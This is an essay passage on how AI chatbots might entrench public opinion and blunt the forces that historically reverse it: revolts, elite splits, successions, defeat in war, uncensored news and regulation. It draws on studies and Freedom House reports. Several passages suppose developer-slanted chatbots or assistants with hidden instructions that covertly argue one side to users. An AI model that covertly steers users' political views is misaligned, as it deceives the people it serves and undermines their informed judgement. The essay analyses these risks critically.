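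People also add variety of their own. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems that revised one another's stories lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI kept more of it. It also mentions preliminary evidence that opinions become less polarised in mixed groups. This fits the last row of the table above, in which residents who write from their own experience remove the tilt. That correction depends on direct experience, which residents may have of shop closures on their own street but rarely have of a distant war.

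Developers can change a model whenever they like. Suppose the forum has reached 62% support, as in the second row after ten rounds, and the developer corrects the model to reproduce exactly the mix it learned. Support stays at 62%, because residents keep repeating what they read. If the developer instead makes the model write equally often for both sides, support falls to 51% within five rounds. To reverse the tilt, the developer therefore has to decide which questions deserve equal treatment, and that gives it a good deal of influence over opinion.

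A less intrusive approach is to stop the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train models to detect when a new message only repeats evidence they have already used. The method reduced the amplification in a simulation, but applying it to the whole web would mean tracing the sources of millions of opinions.

Users may not welcome the corrections either, so a company that made them could end up with a less popular product. Röttger and colleagues found that telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't work, so they used reward models to pick the draft that came closest to sounding as extreme as the writer's own text. That cut the exaggeration by 55%, but people then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The corrected versions also made writers seem less confident and clear, and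 they had liked the confidence and clarity of the uncorrected versions.

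## Conditions that make entrenched opinion hard to reverse

A developer can correct a chatbot that exaggerates the size of a majority, if it wants to. When the people in charge like the exaggeration, someone else has to end it. In the past, agreement enforced by governments has ended through revolt, splits among the rulers, failed successions, defeat in war, information from outside and the arrival of new generations. AI could stop each of these from working, though it could also make some of them more effective.

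Private belief, public silence and the institutions that enforce them can outlast the government that imposed a consensus, and each can end at a different time. Suppose the town votes out the council that banned cars from the high street. Some residents still believe the ban was good for shops because they never saw the figures. Others opposed it all along but stay quiet for months because they don't know whether it is safe to speak. The forum's moderator keeps his job and starts hiding posts by the old council's supporters instead.

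### Revolt

In August 2024, a mass uprising in Bangladesh drove out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, whose government had censored and monitored the internet for more than a decade. Her officials had routinely cut off the internet during opposition rallies and did so again during the uprising, but this did not keep her in power. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes what happened next. The essay is the main part of *Freedom on the Net 2026*, a yearly assessment by the American organisation Freedom House.

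Hasina's critics could speak more freely under the interim government. It reportedly outlawed internet shutdowns, and the country had its first year without one since 2016. But her supporters now had reason to keep quiet. The government banned her party from the February 2026 election. By May, more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges, mostly over coverage that seemed too favourable to her party, and mobs had burned down the offices of the two leading independent newspapers.

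AI could help a government stop such an uprising early. Police use of face recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China somewhat. AI could also help organisers, since a short conversation with an AI can get people who already support a cause to act on it. Neither finding comes from a country close to revolution. Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 because its forces were willing to shoot protesters.

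### Splits among the rulers and failed successions

Soldiers are not always willing to suppress opposition. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, where opponents of the coup had gathered. The coup collapsed within three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved before the end of the year.

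An automated force would remove this exit, because nobody in it could refuse. AI could also make it harder for officials to plot. They have to find out who agrees with them before they can act, and software that reads their messages might expose them first. But an automated force needs very few operators, so a faction that took over its controls would not have to win over any soldiers. Splits might therefore become rarer but more decisive. No ruler has yet depended on such a force in a split, so this is conjecture.

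Spain's dictatorship ended after a succession did not go as the regime had planned. In 1969 General Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his heir, and the prince swore loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975. A year later his own parliament voted for a reform law that the new king supported, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

Franco could not check whether the oath was sincere. A dictator with AI could monitor his heir's private conversations for years. The heir would probably know this and hide his views even more carefully, so the dictator might learn little. The dictator could instead have an AI system pursue his goals after his death, as described earlier. 80,000 Hours guesses that a dictator who tried to entrench his rule permanently would have about a 5% chance of success, assuming the technology made it possible.

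### Defeat in war and the beliefs that survived it

The Nazi party ruled Germany for 12 years. Its defeat in 1945 ended its schools, youth organisations and censorship almost at once, but some of what it had taught lasted much longer. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans what they thought of Jews. It counted people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

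About 10% of respondents born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 4% of all respondents. The share among those born in the 1930s was more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after, and the difference remained when Voigtländer and Voth adjusted for education and other personal characteristics. The youngest people in the 1930s group were six when the war ended.

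People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and occupation as children, which could have affected their views. However, the increase was largest in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914, which fits the idea that Nazi teaching built on existing prejudice. Voigtländer and Voth found little sign that exposure to radio or a strong local party organisation mattered, and they think schools probably had the greatest effect. If they are right, a slanted chatbot that children use for their lessons might do more lasting harm than one that argues with adults, but nobody has tested this.

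These results also show the limits of indoctrination. Nine in ten people who grew up under the Nazis were not committed antisemites by this definition half a century later. The survey can't show how many of them had once believed what they were taught and later changed their minds.

A country with a large lead in AI might have no enemy strong enough to defeat it in war. But AI could equally help a regime's opponents defeat it. War can also give a government a reason to tighten its control. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the Iranian government cut most people off from the internet for about 88 days.

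### New generations

Committed antisemites were almost three times as common among Germans born in the 1930s as among those born after 1950. Later generations grew up with different schools and newspapers, so the old beliefs became less common as the people who held them died.

Entrenched opinion can take a long time to change even when nobody enforces it any longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. They estimated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. The gap remained in 2017 and had narrowed very little on most questions since 2002. Even people born after reunification tended to share their East German parents' views.

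Wanting a generous welfare state isn't a mistake, and some East Germans may have had good reasons for it, such as higher local unemployment. The comparison still shows how slowly political attitudes can change after the institutions behind them have gone. By contrast, the demonstrators in Leipzig ended their public silence within weeks.

AI could slow generational change if the government or company that taught the parents also runs the assistant their children use. Young people would feel this first. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* reports that people under 35 still made up more than half of chatbot users in 2026, although their share was falling. But a chatbot could also help young people disagree with their parents, because a teenager can ask it questions she wouldn't dare ask at home.

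### Free access to uncensored news

Access to outside information seems the easiest of these conditions to restore, since a government only has to stop blocking websites. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what people do when they suddenly gain uncensored internet access. In November 2015, they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used tools to get around censorship. They randomly assigned 963 of the others to receive a free VPN for 18 months and the remaining 513 to receive none.

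The researchers also encouraged 650 of the students with a VPN to read foreign news. They sent newsletters about blocked websites for two months, then ran four quizzes over the next two months whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They paid students $2.50 for each correct answer, up to $10 in total.

| | Access alone | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
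| Activated the VPN | 55% | 69% |
| Weekly time on the *New York Times* site after encouragement ended | almost none | about 3.4 minutes |
| Expected growth of China's economy in 2017 | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Planned to apply to graduate school abroad | 21% | 35% |

The figures in the last two rows of the "access alone" column also include students without a VPN, who gave similar answers.

Free VPN access by itself had almost no effect on what students read. In their 2018 draft, Chen and Yang report that 27% of those who activated the VPN hardly used it, and that fewer than 5% of the rest regularly read foreign news. Since 55% of the 313 students given access alone activated it, at most about 2% of them, or six students, became regular readers. Students did respond to another free offer, as 86% of those who won a free account on a video site activated it within a week.

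The newsletters made little difference either, but the quizzes did. The students who took them kept reading for another year after the payments stopped, and read more when big censored stories broke. At the end, 23% renewed the VPN with their own money. Less than 1% of the students without a VPN bought one when given the same offer.

Reading the news also changed what these students thought. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than the other students' on a scale from 0 to 10. They correctly answered about one more of seven questions on recent censored events. They were also more likely to think that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change, but no more likely to say they had joined protests. Across all the measures combined, the typical student moved modestly, from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

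Not all of their new beliefs were more accurate. The students who read foreign news expected the Shanghai stock index to finish 2017 about 261 points below where it did, while the other students' forecasts were only about 56 points too high.

### Why access may not restore demand

Fear doesn't seem to explain why so few students read the news without encouragement, since the chance of getting $2.50 was enough to overcome their reluctance. Chen and Yang also checked whether students were hiding their views from the researchers. Using a method that concealed individual answers, they found that about 70% did not completely trust the central government. The figure was 69% when they asked directly, so students were willing to admit their doubts, at least in a confidential survey.

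Chen and Yang favour the explanation that students expected foreign news to add little to what they could already read. Someone who thinks a newspaper is worthless has no reason to open it, so she never finds out whether she is wrong. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang adds that these students grew up with a censored internet that many Chinese people feel meets their needs. The quizzes got students to try the newspaper, and many found it more useful than they had expected, though the experiment can't rule out that they simply formed a habit.

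Many people did start visiting blocked sites after China blocked Instagram, as described earlier. That is compatible with the result from Beijing, because Instagram's users had lost something they already valued and looked for a way to get it back, while the students in Beijing didn't know what they were missing.

The news didn't spread far on its own. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculated that this was too little to inform the whole student population, even if many more students had free access. If every student had free access and was encouraged to read foreign news, enough would read it for everyone to become informed. That suggests censorship could fail quickly if something made people curious.

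The participants were students at leading universities, at a time when the government mostly tolerated VPNs. Political pressure forced the researchers to stop recruiting early at one university. About a quarter of participants dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates across groups.

Access to foreign media can make people more content with their government. Chen and Yang cite Kern and Hainmueller (2009), who found that East Germans who watched West German television became more supportive of the East German regime. The type of programming probably mattered, since entertainment may make life under a dictatorship easier to bear.

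A domestic chatbot that answers questions about cooking, homework and illness well could reduce curiosity further, because its users would have little reason to look for another one. But a foreign chatbot could save students the trouble of finding a good newspaper. They would still have to know what to ask, because a chatbot usually answers only the question it receives. It could mention censored events without being asked, but passing remarks had very little effect in the eight-week experiment on basic income. The Beijing students had to find the answers themselves, which may partly explain why their reading habits changed.

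### Why governments still switch off the internet

Freedom House found that internet freedom fell for the sixteenth year in a row. From June 2025 to May 2026, conditions got worse in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and better in eight. It paused coverage of another 34 countries and chose the remaining 38 to represent different regions and kinds of government. Because these countries are not a random sample, the overall decline is weaker evidence than what happened in particular countries.

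Iran had the largest decline. As protests spread in January 2026, the government imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days. Another shutdown began in February and lasted 88 days, the longest nationwide one in the 16 years of *Freedom on the Net*. By May, telephone companies were selling "Internet Pro", a connection to the outside world, at five times the normal price, and subscribers had to agree to government surveillance. The authorities also jammed Starlink's satellite internet signals.

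An internet shutdown is a crude form of control that damages businesses and angers people who have no interest in politics. It also stops the government from reaching people through websites and chatbots, and from reading what they write online. A government that could keep people quiet with slanted answers, hidden posts and cameras would have little reason to shut down the internet, so the January shutdown in Iran suggests that these subtler methods failed when the government most needed them.

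Shutdowns don't show that subtler methods fail everywhere, because a government has no need for a shutdown where those methods succeed. Vesteinsson ranks China alongside Iran and Myanmar as the worst places for internet freedom, and China relies mainly on everyday censorship. The February shutdown is also harder to interpret than the January one, because a government under attack may have military reasons for cutting communications.

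Russia is trying to make internet shutdowns less disruptive. In September 2025 the government introduced a list of "socially significant services" that internet companies should keep available during shutdowns, including state media, the social network VK and Max, a state-owned messaging app. A law passed in February 2026 lets the security service order a shutdown whenever the president issues a decree. Mobile internet in Moscow was restricted for 19 days in March.

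The list could also strengthen subtler control. If it included one approved chatbot, that chatbot could argue with people and record their questions while every rival was offline. The system doesn't yet work reliably. In May, people reported that even listed services were unavailable. AI could also make a shutdown less effective, because a language model on someone's laptop keeps working without a connection. It could still explain how earlier governments had fallen, but it would have no information about that day's protest.

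The largest improvements of the year came in Bangladesh and the Gambia, where repressive leaders had lost power. The Gambia's progress has been slower and steadier. Almost ten years after Yahya Jammeh left office, officials are still loosening his censorship rules, and a data-protection law passed only in December 2025. For the first time in several years, Freedom House found no reports of arrests or violence against bloggers and online journalists there.

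### Choosing another AI provider

If one company slants its chatbot, people can correct for the slant by comparing its answers with a competitor's. Their choice of chatbots has been widening. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives shares of American visits to seven chatbot websites in October. ChatGPT had 62.9%, Gemini 16.5% and Claude 14.8%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the squares. One divided by that total gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated:

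1 ÷ (0.629² + 0.165² + 0.148² + 0.026² + 0.011² + 0.011² + 0.010²) ≈ 2.2

Momentic's reported growth rates imply that the figure was about 1.7 a year earlier. These numbers exclude apps. The Decoder also points out that Google can lead people to Gemini through Android phones and its search engine, so some users may never have deliberately chosen it.

American visits to ChatGPT's website rose by 14% over the year, and its share fell only because its rivals grew faster, so the fall doesn't prove that people switch easily. Many of the rivals' users may be new to chatbots or use several at once. Leaving an assistant that has years of someone's conversations could be harder than trying a second one, although many chatbots can summarize a user's preferences for her to take elsewhere. A slant also gives her no reason to leave unless she notices it.

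The number of AI companies matters less if they all have to follow one government's political rules, as in China. Competition also requires that people be able to reach the competing chatbots. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president ordered internet companies to send all international traffic through a single state-owned firm. The government could use that firm to block every foreign chatbot at once.

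### Courts, journalists and elections

Courts can stop a government from restricting speech if judges are independent and act in time. By June 2026, 19 American states had passed laws requiring age checks on social media, and most of them were on hold because of lawsuits. In most cases, district courts found that the laws probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. But a year earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. Courts can also act too late to protect an individual. Police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days for posting a joke about a murdered political activist.

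Journalists can expose hidden restrictions, but rules against AI fakes can give officials a way to stop that reporting. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí banned the deliberate spread of AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. In May 2026, police there arrested two online journalists anyway, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. India now requires platforms to remove content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. That hardly gives a platform time to check whether an item is a harmful fake or accurate reporting.

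Competitive elections let people act on beliefs they keep to themselves. In December 2016, Gambians voted Jammeh out after 22 years. He refused to leave until neighbouring countries sent troops, so the vote revealed opposition to him but was not enough to remove him. Banning a party limits what even a secret ballot can reveal. Hasina's remaining supporters could vote in Bangladesh's February 2026 election, but not for her party.

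### Anonymity

People can criticise a government more safely when they are anonymous, so anonymity matters most for whether they speak out in public. It also protects people who want to read about a forbidden subject, and what they read might change their private beliefs.

Laws that protect children online are making it harder to stay anonymous. By June, politicians in ten of the 38 countries in *Freedom on the Net 2026* had proposed, passed or introduced age checks for social media or similar services. A platform may ask for a photo of the user's face or an identity card. Hackers who broke into a company that handled such checks for the chat platform Discord may have obtained 70,000 identity photos.

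Governments can also use age checks for political surveillance. A bill in Turkey would require platforms to verify ages only through a government identity system, which would link every social media account to a real name. Turkish courts regularly imprison people for criticising the president online. China has required real names since at least 2012. Age checks in democracies have less alarming uses, and children often get around them. In one Australian survey, 85% of respondents under 16 still used social media after the country banned it for their age group. No study has yet shown whether age checks make adults more careful about what they say.

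### The EU's ban on manipulation, and who can check

The European Union (EU) has banned some forms of AI manipulation since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
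3. The techniques significantly impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Harm can be financial, physical or psychological. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, but it does not cover ordinary persuasion.

The fourth condition, significant harm, makes the ban hard to use against political influence. An assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against basic income might count as deceptive, but a person who changes her mind as a result has not obviously suffered harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in this sense. A regulator might reply that scale and cumulative effects also count, and that misleading millions of voters is worse than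 misleading one. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities have to judge each case on its facts, and the European Commission's guidelines are not binding.

The ban is still in force. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act but postponed mainly the requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, some of which concern surveillance, such as indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. The law doesn't cover AI that governments use only for national security, which includes some of the systems that most affect dissent.

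A ban also needs someone who can find violations. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models from companies that develop general-purpose AI. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office can fine these companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Systems must now also tell people that they are talking to an AI, which is a weaker measure than the warnings about persuasion described earlier.

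The office has few people for this work, with only 36 in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents, not manipulation.

To find every hidden instruction, auditors would need access to the system prompts and a sample of real conversations as well as the model. Sharing those conversations creates a privacy risk, because they may reveal users' political views. Auditors also have to be independent of the government they might need to criticise. Chinese regulators, for example, use their extensive powers over chatbots to enforce censorship, so much of the public evidence about those chatbots comes from researchers abroad.
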